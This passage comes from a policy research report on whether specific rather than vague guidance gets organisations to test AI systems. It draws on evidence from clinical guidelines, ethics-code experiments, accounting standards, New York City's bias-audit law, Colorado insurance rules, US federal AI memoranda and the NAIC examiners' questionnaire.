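| Release pressure and low priority | Over 120 of 161 studies; seven of eight at one start-up | Leaves it |
| No internal owner | 19 of 27 companies in *AlphaEval* left testing to developers as a side task | Leaves it, unless the rule requires a named person |
| No consequence for skipping | Rarely stated; four of Harvey and colleagues' 12 cited weak incentives | Leaves it |

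### When the stated reason is not the real one

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, watched people at work as well as asking them questions. In 2023 they spent about 22 hours in meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation that wanted its staff to adopt responsible-AI practices. Its governance team wrote templates with step-by-step instructions and offered training and active coaching, but the data scientists largely ignored them. One filled in a system design template but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. One team completed its templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if they were mandatory.

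The study covers only one organisation, and the researchers relied on notes because they could not record. But it is a rare case where staff had detailed guidance and help in using it, and still did very little. They saw responsible AI as abstract and remote from their work, so they might well have blamed abstract guidance if surveyed. More detailed templates would probably not have changed their behaviour.

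Their indifference may not have been permanent. The same researchers later showed 29 practitioners, most with no special commitment to responsible AI, stories about harm their own systems might cause. Those who read vivid, surprising stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones. The researchers measured attention in a single session and did not check whether anyone later ran a test.

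Interviews probably miss many people like these data scientists. Harvey and colleagues sent cold emails to 73 practitioners, which led to one interview. They warn that their sample probably over-represents people who had struggled with public tests. Someone who has never tried to test for bias has little to say about choosing a metric and is unlikely to volunteer for an interview about it. The interview studies therefore probably overstate technical obstacles and understate lack of interest.

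Firms also have reason to be guarded in what they tell a consultation. A firm that doesn't want to test can blame unclear guidance without consequence, while telling its regulator that the release date mattered more would be awkward. But a firm that hopes to avoid testing takes a risk by asking for clarity, because it may get a rule that requires the test. The complaint is therefore more credible when a firm specifies the rule it wants, which most of the FCA's respondents did not do. Some wanted reassurance, or "regulatory comfort", as much as instruction, and a small number proposed a safe harbour for firms that disclosed their test results, including failures.

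## Does more specific guidance get followed more often?

A firm that blames vague guidance for not testing its AI might not run the tests under clearer guidance either. An experiment can check this by giving one group a vague instruction and another a precise one, then comparing what they do. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with firms and AI tests, but researchers have run similar ones with doctors, finance chiefs and employees. The medical studies suggest that specific guidance is followed more often, while the studies of business conduct have mixed results.

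### Doctors and clinical guidelines

Medical guidelines resemble guidance on AI testing in that many recommend tests, some are much more precise than others, and doctors can often ignore them without penalty. In an experiment published in 2000, Shekelle and colleagues randomly gave doctors either a specific or a nonspecific guideline and asked which diagnostic tests they would order for patients described in short written cases. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (2006), doctors with the specific version ordered significantly more tests for patients who needed them and significantly fewer for patients who did not.

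Specific wording helped the doctors choose the right patients to test, rather than leading them to order more tests for everyone. Similarly, an AI team with only vague advice might test a harmless model thoroughly and skip a risky one. A survey that only counts tests would not show whether specific guidance had improved those choices.

Because Shekelle and colleagues assigned the guidelines at random, the wording probably caused the difference. But the patients were hypothetical, so ordering a test took no effort. Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues (1998) studied real consultations in *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice*. For three months, 61 Dutch general practitioners filled in a form after each consultation to which one of ten national guidelines applied. The forms covered 12,880 decisions, on conditions ranging from acne to type 2 diabetes,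 and the researchers compared each decision with one of 47 recommendations. Four members of the team also judged whether each recommendation had attributes such as being vague or controversial.

| Attribute of the recommendation | Followed when it had the attribute | Followed when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and non-specific | 36% | 67% |
| Controversial | 35% | 68% |
| Requires a change of routine | 44% | 67% |
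| Based on research evidence | 71% | 57% |

The doctors followed clear recommendations almost twice as often as vague ones, but the wording may not account for the whole difference. Experts often write vaguely because the evidence is weak or they disagree, and doctors may have ignored those recommendations for the same reasons. In a regression analysis, vagueness, controversy and the need to change routines appeared to have mainly independent effects, but together they explained only 17 per cent of the variation in compliance. Grol and colleagues acknowledged that only controlled trials could show cause and effect.

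The 12,880 decisions concerned only 47 recommendations, so a few unpopular vague ones could account for much of the gap. The four assessors agreed only moderately about which recommendations had which attributes. Someone also had to decide what counted as following a vague recommendation, and researchers face the same difficulty when they count firms that follow an AI principle.

Vague wording cannot explain most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, even if it caused the whole gap in compliance between vague and clear recommendations. The doctors departed from a recommendation in 4,965 decisions, and in 3,511 of these (71 per cent) the recommendation was already clear. If they had followed the vague recommendations as often as the clear ones, overall compliance would have risen only from 61 to 67 per cent.

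In the Dutch data, vagueness and controversy lowered doctors' compliance by about the same amount, which suggests a problem for anyone writing rules on AI testing. If a regulator makes "test for fairness" precise by choosing one of the competing metrics, any compliance gained through clarity may be lost because many practitioners think the metric measures the wrong thing. A new test would also change a development team's routine, and doctors were less likely to follow recommendations that changed theirs.

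### What later medical research adds

Researchers have rarely repeated Shekelle's experiment. The 2006 review found no other comparison of different ways of wording a recommendation. Five years later, *How can we improve guideline use?* screened 1,348 search results for studies of the features that make guidelines easier to use. Only 18 qualified. One was a randomised trial, one was an observational study, and many of the others collected doctors' opinions.

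Not all of those opinions favour more detail. In a survey about cancer guidelines, 756 doctors were more encouraged to use a guideline when it had strong supporting evidence and was flexible enough to suit local conditions. A survey of 261 dermatologists found support for concise recommendations. A recommendation can be both concise and specific, but it is harder to make one both precise and adaptable to every hospital.

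Some doctors want guidance that is both specific and flexible. In *User perceptions of surgical antimicrobial prophylaxis guidelines in orthopaedic surgery* (2025), surgeons at an Australian hospital discussed its guidelines on giving antibiotics to prevent infection. One consultant said that the guidance "needs to be more specific", then conceded that guidelines could not do their job if they were too specific. The consultant also disliked "just following a flow chart" with complex patients. These surgeons seem to have wanted detailed advice that fitted their patients, which a general guideline cannot easily give.

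Guideline writers also can't always be precise. *Evidence-informed language* (2025), a survey of medical students and specialists in German-speaking countries, examined how the wording of recommendations affects intentions to treat. Where the evidence is weak, writers have trouble stating how many patients should receive a treatment, and they disagree on how often a given phrase should lead a doctor to act. Terms that only sound quantitative were associated with intentions to treat both too many patients and too few. *Evidence-informed language* suggested describing the kinds of patients most likely to benefit. A regulator that can't justify a numerical threshold for an AI test could similarly describe the kinds of system that most need testing.

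### Software developers and AI practitioners

Studies of software developers have mostly tested whether general guidance has any effect. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the other half that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

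Participants then read 11 vignettes about matters such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected official tests and reduced a car's pollution only during them. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code were willing to build the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not.

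This is weak evidence that the code has no effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 27 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. The questionnaire also recorded only what people said they would do, and real pressure from a manager might make the code more or less useful.

The experiment compared a short principle with a longer set of principles, since the control group heard about "strong ethical standards". The result suggests that adding more principles may achieve little. The experiment did not test a specific rule, such as one against software that detects official tests, which might have worked much better.

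Knowing about a real case was associated with a clearer difference. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would build the cheating software, but 12 of the other 44 would. The researchers didn't assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. The result does fit the earlier finding by Nahar and colleagues that vivid stories led practitioners to think about harm for longer. A concrete example may make guidance more persuasive as well as easier to understand.

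Examples also helped practitioners trying to understand the EU AI Act. For *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) built an online questionnaire that determines a system's risk category under the Act. Users could open explanations of legal terms and see how the rules applied to example systems. The researchers watched 11 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff use the tool on their own AI projects, then recorded how 67 others used it alone. They concluded that clear explanations and practical examples can significantly improve classification.

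That supports the idea that people need help applying broad legal language to their own systems. It doesn't show that they would then test those systems, and there was no comparison group working from the Act's text alone. Classification also comes before most of the time-consuming work. An engineer can correctly conclude in an afternoon that a recruitment tool is high-risk, while the company may need months to gather the data and run the tests.

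More detailed guidance does not always improve the tests. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations with automated testers in which both the broadest and the most specific descriptions of a risk led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between.

### When precise rules invite workarounds

People who want to break a general rule can often persuade themselves that it does not apply. If a company tells its buyers to "avoid conflicts of interest", a buyer can accept concert tickets from a supplier and reason that they won't affect any decision. That excuse is harder to make when the rule is "Do not accept gifts from suppliers".

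Mulder, Jordan and Rink (2015), in *The effect of specific and general rules on ethical decisions*, found across five studies that specific rules promoted ethical decisions more strongly than general ones. They attributed the difference to people rationalising less under specific rules, and ruled out greater fear of punishment as an explanation.

This suggests that precise wording can influence people's consciences even without a greater fear of punishment, an effect that the simple model of compliance costs leaves out. A developer might tell herself that an informal look at some outputs counts as "appropriate testing", but she would find it harder to tell herself that it satisfies a rule requiring a comparison of error rates.

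The specific rules did not affect conduct they didn't name. A buyer might refuse a supplier's tickets but let the supplier hire a relative. General rules had a weaker effect overall, but their effect varied less with the type of behaviour. By analogy, a lender with a rule to compare approval rates for men and women may run that test faithfully and never consider age.

Mulder and colleagues found no additional benefit from combining general and specific rules, possibly because people read the general rule in light of the specific one. Black recommended roughly that combination for financial regulation. A regulator using both could still punish a firm under the broad principle, as the FSA did with Citigroup, but the principle may do less to guide staff beforehand.

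Hassan, Pandey and Pandey found the opposite in a pair of vignette experiments on ethical guidelines from managers, reported in *Should Managers Provide General or Specific Ethical Guidelines to Employees* (2020). Guidelines reduced the likelihood of unethical behaviour, but general ones worked better than specific ones, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. Mulder and colleagues' work suggests a possible explanation: a specific rule does well only when it closely matches the decision at hand. The two sets of experiments conflict, so it would be unwise to assume that specific rules always work better, even for individuals.

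In accounting, the decision-makers studied had more experience and stronger reasons to look for loopholes. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments with chief financial officers, who were less likely to report aggressively (in a way that flatters the company's accounts) under a less precise standard than under a more precise one. The officers also agreed with each other more under the less precise standard, although people usually expect precise rules to produce agreement.

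A precise standard can show a finance chief exactly how far a company may go. If a standard requires a company to record as debt any lease that covers at least 75 per cent of a machine's working life, the company can sign a lease for 74 per cent and keep the debt off its balance sheet. If the standard instead applies whenever the company has in substance bought the machine, stopping at 74 per cent offers no protection, and a finance chief who fears a regulator or a lawsuit may record the lease as debt to be safe. Calfee and Craswell predicted this kind of caution for people who face uncertain rules and serious penalties.

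The experiments also varied the strength of the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's financial reporting. A strong committee made officers report less aggressively under the precise standard, but made no difference under the less precise one. Someone who can question a decision to stop at 74 per cent may therefore reduce the loophole problem without rewriting the standard. This is a reason to combine a precise AI testing rule with a reviewer who can ask why a team chose a particular dataset.

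In a theoretical paper, Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021) compared rules, which apply the same benchmark to every project, with principles, which let the benchmark vary with the circumstances. They concluded that when companies' projects differ, principles give investors more relevant information but are harder to enforce. The finance chiefs' caution under imprecise standards may therefore depend on their expecting enforcement. Most firms that use voluntary AI guidance have little reason to expect it.

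Working around a testing rule also differs from working around an accounting rule, because the firm usually has to run the test first. Suppose a lender must keep the ratio of women's to men's approval rates at 0.80 or above. Its model approves 800 of 1,000 men and 632 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.79. The lender can pass by approving eight more women and changing nothing else. That does little for fairness, but the lender has measured the gap, and a reviewer can see that it only just passed.

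### From a patient to a product release

Before guidance leads to a completed AI test, someone at the firm must understand the guidance, intend to follow it, obtain the data and staff, and persuade whoever controls the release date to wait for the result. The vignette experiments cover understanding and intention. Grol and colleagues also recorded what doctors did, but a doctor deciding on a test for one patient doesn't have to delay a product. None of these studies shows that more specific wording would get a company to release a model later.

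The clearest difference between medical tests and AI tests is cost. A doctor can order a blood test in a minute, and somebody else usually pays for it. Suppose an AI product will earn £100,000 a week once it launches, and a bias test takes two weeks to run. Under a vague principle, the team spends another week choosing the metric, so testing delays £300,000 of revenue. A rule that specifies the metric reduces this to £200,000, but a manager who was unwilling to wait three weeks may also be unwilling to wait two.

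Doctors also get much more practice applying guidelines than AI companies do. The general practitioners in Grol's study recorded an average of 211 decisions each in three months, so following a clear recommendation could become a habit. A company may release a major model only a few times a year, and the next one may need different tests.

The person who reads the guidance at an AI company often has little say in whether the company follows it. An engineer may be convinced by a precise test protocol and still lose the argument over the release date. Chief financial officers are more like the people who make such decisions, so the accounting experiments may be a better guide than the medical studies to how senior managers would respond. But the accounting experiments concern flattering accounts, which a company can avoid by reporting more cautiously, whereas AI testing requires additional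 work. The medical studies are more like AI testing in this way, because many of the recommendations they examined asked doctors to do something.

People also differ in whether they expect complying to be useful. A doctor who orders the right test can expect it to help the patient. At the start-up in *Engaged AI Governance*, teams met several requirements of the EU AI Act by documenting what they already did, and developers rated the benefits beyond compliance as "negligible". A more detailed documentation rule could improve those documents without leading to more testing.

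However, firms may respond to precise rules more strongly than doctors do. Large firms employ lawyers and compliance staff, who can cite a clear legal duty to a manager who wants to skip a test. The Dutch guidelines were only professional advice, so if clear wording helped there, it might help more in a binding rule with regular inspections. The experiments do not test this, because none gave companies the same legal duty in both vague and precise forms.

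Comparing laws with vague guidance rarely isolates the effect of specificity, because precise laws such as New York City's bias audit law usually differ in enforcement too. A regulator could get better evidence by randomly sending half its firms a principle and the other half a test protocol, with the same deadline and chance of inspection, then asking all of them for their test records.

Such a trial would need about 40 firms in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the gap that Grol and colleagues observed, between 36 and 67 per cent. The 84 health insurers that answered the American states' testing questions would be just enough. Detecting a rise from 70 to 80 per cent would take about 290 firms in each group, more than most national regulators could find in a single industry.

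## What happened when AI testing expectations were made specific?

No regulator appears to have run a trial that changed only how specific its AI testing expectations were. New York City, Colorado, the White House and the state insurance regulators have each added more detailed expectations to broad principles on AI, but each also changed other things. Their experience still shows what else has to be in place before a specific expectation leads to a test.

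### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023.

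The law and DCWP's rules specify what the auditor must calculate. The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool decides who gets an interview, a group's selection rate is the share of applicants in that group who get one.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
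| Asian | 250 | 70 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Hispanic | 150 | 39 | 26% | 0.87 |
| Black | 200 | 45 | 22.5% | 0.75 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, so the 0.75 ratio for Black applicants would worry a lawyer. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool. The audit does not cover age or disability.

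When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates, then divides it by the highest share of any group. Suppose a tool scores 600 men and 400 women, and 318 of the men (53 per cent) and 182 of the women (45.5 per cent) score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.86. If the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 40 of them are men, then 6.7 per cent of men and 2.5 per cent of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.375. The employer would publish the 0.86. A precise rule can therefore lead employers to report a number that doesn't measure the disparity in who gets interviewed.

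### How many employers posted an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports on a search by 155 student investigators for the disclosures required of 391 employers during the New York law's first year. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13. Health insurers and hospitals reported much higher rates of bias testing, although the New York rule was far more specific than any they had to follow. The figures are not directly comparable, because the students looked for public documents while the surveys relied on organisations' own answers.

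The low count doesn't show that 373 employers broke the law. Some may have used no automated tool, or used one in a way the law doesn't cover. Under DCWP's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of a human. Suppose two companies buy the same screening software. If one automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60, and the other shows recruiters the score beside the CV and tells them to give both equal weight, only the first needs an audit. A jobseeker can't tell which company is which, and the second company's recruiters may still follow the score every time.

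The rule is much less specific about who has to run the test than about how to run it. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and does not have to disclose the decision. A missing audit could therefore mean either that the employer broke the law or that its tool is outside the law's scope, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The 18 audits among 391 employers would be a compliance rate of 90 per cent if only 20 of those employers used covered tools, but 9 per cent if 200 did.

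Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.80. The tools may have performed that well, but an employer that got a worse result could stop using the tool, decide the law did not apply, or keep the audit private and hope nobody asked for it. Publishing a poor ratio gives rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination claim, whereas publishing nothing risks only a fine. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the high ratios.

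### How the city checked

The fines add up because each day of use counts as a separate violation. The first violation costs up to $500 and each later one up to $1,500, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500. At a hypothetical price of $20,000, an audit would cost less than the expected fine if the chance of paying that maximum exceeded about 4 per cent.

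The chance has probably been lower than that. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that called DCWP's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools in two years. Few candidates know that a tool has scored them, and even fewer would know to look for an audit. Some complaints may also never have reached DCWP, since three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline did not.

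DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's team reviewed the same 32 and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). One company could account for several of those instances, so they do not mean that 17 companies broke the law. Even so, the two teams applied the same rule to the same companies and got very different results. A precise metric is easy to check only if the reviewer knows what a proper audit looks like. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists inadequate reviews of bias audits, incomplete records and little proactive enforcement among the Comptroller's findings.

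The Comptroller's auditors found apparent violations at companies that DCWP had cleared, which makes it harder to attribute the low count entirely to tools outside the law's scope. The findings also suggest that weak verification was a bigger problem than vague wording, at least among employers that knew the law covered them.

DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and in early 2026 lawyers and consultants were telling employers to expect stricter enforcement. If the city checks more often while the wording of the duty stays the same, a second count of published audits would help show whether the problem was a lack of verification or the definition of a covered tool. A large rise would suggest that verification had been lacking. If employers instead responded by giving their tools' scores slightly less formal weight, the count would barely change, and the fault would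 lie in the definition.

### Colorado's insurance rules

Colorado regulated insurers rather than employers, and began with how companies manage AI. SB 21-169, passed in 2021, forbids insurers to use outside consumer data in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. Outside data is information that supplements the usual facts about a customer, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and court records. The ban also covers algorithms and models that use this data. The law is separate from Colorado's general AI Act, which legislators repealed in 2026.

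The legislature left the details to the state's Division of Insurance, which worked on a governance rule and a testing rule. The governance rule has applied to life insurers since November 2023, and the Division extended it to private car insurers and health insurers in October 2025. An insurer must have:

- written principles, board oversight and a committee drawn from several parts of the company
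- an inventory of its outside data sources and the models that use them
- a documented description of its tests for unfair discrimination, with the methods, assumptions and results, and what it did about any problem
- continuing checks on model performance that account for drift
- a process for choosing and overseeing suppliers

The rule is close to what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. It goes further than the UK's fairness principle or the NAIC's Model Bulletin, because if an insurer had a committee but no test results, its file would be obviously incomplete. But the insurer still chooses the metric, the comparison groups and how large a gap needs attention.

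The testing rule would have settled most of those choices. In September 2023 the Division published a draft that would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their first name, surname and address. Insurers would then have compared approval decisions and prices across racial groups, after adjusting for factors such as age, tobacco use and the type of policy. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5 per cent in the price per $1,000 of cover, would have triggered further tests to find out whether the outside data was responsible.

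Colorado's draft is stricter than New York's practice in one important way. Suppose that, after the adjustments, a life insurer approves 88 per cent of white applicants and 82 per cent of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.93 (82 divided by 88), which few employment lawyers would worry about. Under Colorado's draft, the insurer would have to investigate the six-point gap. The draft also dealt with missing data on race by telling insurers how to estimate it.

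The Division had still not finalized the draft when it extended the governance rule in October 2025, more than four years after the legislature passed the law. This may be partly because groups with different values struggle to agree on precise wording, as Diver predicted. The regulator would also have to defend a fixed threshold, whereas insurers would defend their own thresholds if the rule only required them to document their tests.

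Outsiders cannot yet tell how much testing Colorado's governance rule produced, because state law keeps insurers' filings confidential. Life insurers had to send the Division a progress report in June 2024, a full compliance report that December, and another every year after that. The public does not know how many insurers tested, which metrics they chose or how many found a gap. The Division can follow up on a thin answer, so verification may be working well out of public view.

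The governance rule avoids the main weakness of New York's law by requiring insurers to claim an exemption in writing. A life insurer that uses no outside consumer data or models built on it is exempt from most of the rule, but an officer of the company has to sign a statement saying so. A false statement puts that officer at risk. The regulator should therefore receive either a report or a signed statement from each insurer, and an insurer that sends neither has plainly failed to comply.

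### From principles to practices in federal agencies

The US government has tried both approaches on its own agencies. Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, set out nine principles for civilian agencies' use of AI. For example, agencies should use AI that is accurate and reliable, and should monitor it regularly. The order did not specify how to test for any of this, but it did contain some precise duties, including a requirement that each agency publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses.

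Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked what agencies had done under this order, an earlier one on American leadership in AI, and the AI in Government Act. They read the three texts line by line and found 45 legal requirements. Using public information, they could verify that the government had carried out fewer than 40 per cent of them. Nearly half of the agencies they examined, including some that demonstrably used machine learning, had not published an inventory.

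Vagueness is a poor explanation for the missing inventories, because an instruction to publish a list once a year is much harder to misunderstand than a principle such as "reliable". The order was binding, but it carried no penalty for a missing list, and nobody outside the agency routinely checked for one. The researchers attribute the failures to weak bureaucratic capacity. Some agencies may also have compiled inventories without publishing them, and the researchers could not have seen those.

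Even published inventories were often incomplete or inaccurate. In December 2023, GAO reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Five of the 20 had provided comprehensive information, and the other 15 had gaps or errors in their inventories.

In a March 2024 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, replaced general principles with minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, such as software that helps decide a benefit claim or control a medical device. The Trump administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025 but kept the idea of minimum practices for what it calls high-impact AI.

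| | What agencies must do about testing | What happens to AI that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 order | Use AI that is accurate, reliable and regularly monitored | Agency plans how to bring it into line or retire it |
| 2024 memorandum | Test in realistic conditions, obtain an independent evaluation, monitor, and assess fairness where rights are at stake | Agency stops using it after 1 December 2024, unless it has an extension or waiver |
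| 2025 memorandum | Test before deployment, assess the likely impact and monitor | Agency stops using it if it still falls short after April 2026, unless it has a waiver |

Neither memorandum sets a metric or a pass mark. An agency testing software that flags suspicious benefit claims still has to decide how many honest claimants it can tolerate flagging. The 2025 version also drops the separate duty to assess fairness, so it is less specific about bias than the earlier one. It is fairly specific about timing, however. An agency that can't see a supplier's code or data must still find another way to test the model, for example by sending it queries and examining the answers.

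The shutdown deadline had a visible effect. In December 2024, agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI and identified 227 of them as affecting rights or safety. OMB gave agencies up to another year to complete the minimum practices for about 200 uses. This can be read as a poor result, because many of the covered systems were running without the full set of checks. But each extension also indicates that an official compared a particular system with the required practices and found something missing, and the 2020 principles produced no comparable record.

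The improvement may have little to do with the more specific wording. By 2024 each major agency had a chief AI officer responsible for the work, ChatGPT had made AI a political priority, and OMB was reviewing requests for more time. Officials might have ignored a clearly written list in 2021, but now their superiors were asking about it, and ignoring it might mean having to switch off a system.

Agencies also have considerable discretion. A chief AI officer can decide in writing that a system doesn't meet the definition of high-impact AI, or can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The agency must track its waivers and publish a summary of them. This is better than New York's arrangement, which lets employers keep their reasoning private, but the official who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants to use the system.

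GAO reported in July 2025 that AI uses at 11 selected agencies had risen from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. If an agency's AI uses double while its testing staff stays the same size, each system gets half as much attention on average, however clear the instructions are. Agencies also write their own inventories, which can record that someone tested a system without showing the data, the score or the decision that followed.

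### The insurance examiners' questionnaire

State insurance regulators left the Model Bulletin's mild advice on testing in place and wrote better questions for the officials who examine insurers. The NAIC proposed an AI Systems Evaluation Tool in the summer of 2025, and has since renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose. Examiners can use it alongside their existing handbooks, and can adapt or leave out any part of it. It is not a certification programme, a rating system or a new law, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*.

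The fifth draft, from NAIC (2026), has four questionnaires, which the regulators call exhibits.

| Exhibit | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems and models in each area of the business, how many directly affect consumers or have a material financial impact, and a model inventory |
| B | Its written AI programme, including governance, testing procedures and oversight of suppliers, as a narrative or a checklist |
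| C | Details of each high-risk model, including its limits, its tests and the date of the latest one |
| D | The data behind its models, from a list of 25 types such as criminal convictions, voice analysis and weather |

Exhibit C contains the most useful questions about testing. The insurer has to discuss how it validated the model before release, how it monitors the model now, and how it tests the model's outputs for issues such as drift, accuracy and unfair discrimination. The next line has space for the "last date of model testing". In the NAIC's earlier survey, an insurer could answer a question about bias testing with a yes and a description of its committee. A missing date is harder to hide, although the insurer does not have to say which test it ran or what score the model got.

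Other changes make it harder to substitute a policy for a test. Insurers that complete the checklist in Exhibit B now cite the document and page where each procedure appears. The narrative version covers whether a model's validators are independent of its developers, which was missing from the version in NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) earlier in the year.

At a meeting in August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency that specialises in insurers, told regulators that two companies could have the same policy but very different governance in practice. When asked about governance, companies most consistently answered that a human was "in the loop". Most of these answers came in conversation, and Imsirovic had not seen much documentation. He advised looking for occasions when monitoring led a company to change a threshold or restrict a model, and said a dashboard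 that never leads to any change is weak evidence.

The insurer still decides which models are high-risk, and so which belong in Exhibit C. Examiners can challenge this by requesting the company's risk assessment and its inventory, which lists each model's risk before any safeguards. The instructions to Exhibit B state that its questions are not meant to create new requirements for insurers' AI programmes. An insurer that has never tested a model for bias can say so without breaking any rule in the supplement, though the answer may lead an examiner to investigate whether the model breaks discrimination law.

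### What the industry objected to

Trade associations for life, health, property, mutual and reinsurance companies had criticised the pilot before it began, in a joint letter of 5 December 2025 quoted in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025). They called the pilot one-sided because regulators could choose whether to take part and companies could not. They also objected that it had no defined length, that states could use the tool in both financial and market-conduct examinations, and that it might start before anyone could comment on a final version. Above all, they feared penalties for "negative" findings. They wanted participation to be voluntary and the answers to be used only to improve the tool.

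The last request has some merit. The states gave health insurers a similar assurance in their 2024 survey, which probably made the answers more candid, because a company that expects a penalty will have its lawyers draft the reply. But if bad answers never have consequences, the questionnaire gives an insurer little reason to start testing. Regulators could use protected answers to learn how common testing is, then use unprotected examinations to make it more common, since a single exercise cannot easily do both.

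Other objections concerned how much an insurer would have to disclose. Regulators edited the second draft line by line with the industry at a meeting in Florida (NAIC, 2025). One comment letter published by NAIC proposed leaving the questions about data to NAIC's privacy working group. After requests from trade groups and others, later drafts limited several questions to "material" AI systems and removed some references to indirect effects. These edits spare insurers from describing trivial software, but also give them more room to decide that a model is too minor to mention.

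Generalised linear models, which insurers widely use to set prices, caused a similar argument. At a February 2026 meeting, one speaker asked why the draft no longer defined them (NAIC, 2026). The fifth draft restores the definition and counts these models separately. If the draft had left them out altogether, an insurer could have priced most of its policies with models that no examiner asked about.

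### The pilot and the autumn meeting

Ten states had signed up for the pilot by early 2026, and California and Louisiana later brought the total to 12. The pilot ran from March to September, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), and the regulators chose which companies to include. Some states added the questions to an examination they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate inquiry. Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* describes a pilot request as effectively an early examination that could influence what regulators look at later.

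The NAIC planned to publish the fifth draft in September for 30 days of comment and a sixth in October for 14 days, then consider a seventh for adoption at its Fall National Meeting. No adopted text seems to have appeared by 5 December.

Regulators have not published how many pilot companies had tested their high-risk models, or how recently. They surveyed the companies about what answering the questions was like, which should improve the questions but will not show whether they led to more tests. Regulators could find out by sending Exhibit C to the same companies a year later and comparing the testing dates. Companies outside the pilot would be an imperfect comparison group, since the states may have picked insurers that already used a lot of AI.

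If testing did increase, that would be evidence that verification had an effect, because the Model Bulletin and the discrimination laws behind it would not have changed. The main change would be that an examiner had asked for the date. Some of the effect might still come from specificity, because companies can also learn from a list of questions what regulators consider a proper test. An insurer unsure what the Bulletin's advice on "bias" involved could infer it from the questions in Exhibit C.

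### Comparing the four cases

The table separates the federal order from the later memoranda, and Colorado's governance rule from its draft test.

| Case | Specificity | Binding force | Verification | Public evidence of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | High for the test, lower for who must run it | Legal duty with daily fines | Independent auditor, but weak checks by the city | 18 of 391 employers posted an audit |
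| Colorado governance rule | Medium: testing records, no set metric | Legal duty | Yearly reports to the regulator | None; reports are confidential |
| Colorado draft testing rule | High: method and thresholds | None while a draft | None while a draft | None |
| Federal order, 2020 | Low for testing, high for inventories | Binding on agencies, no penalty | Little routine checking | Nearly half of agencies published no inventory |
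| Federal memoranda, 2024 and 2025 | Medium: required practices, no pass marks | Binding; agencies must stop using AI that falls short | Mostly agencies' own reports, with some OMB and GAO review | Extensions for about 200 uses in 2024 |
| NAIC supplement | Medium: set questions, no set tests | Examiners can require answers; no new duty to test | Examiners review the answers | None yet |

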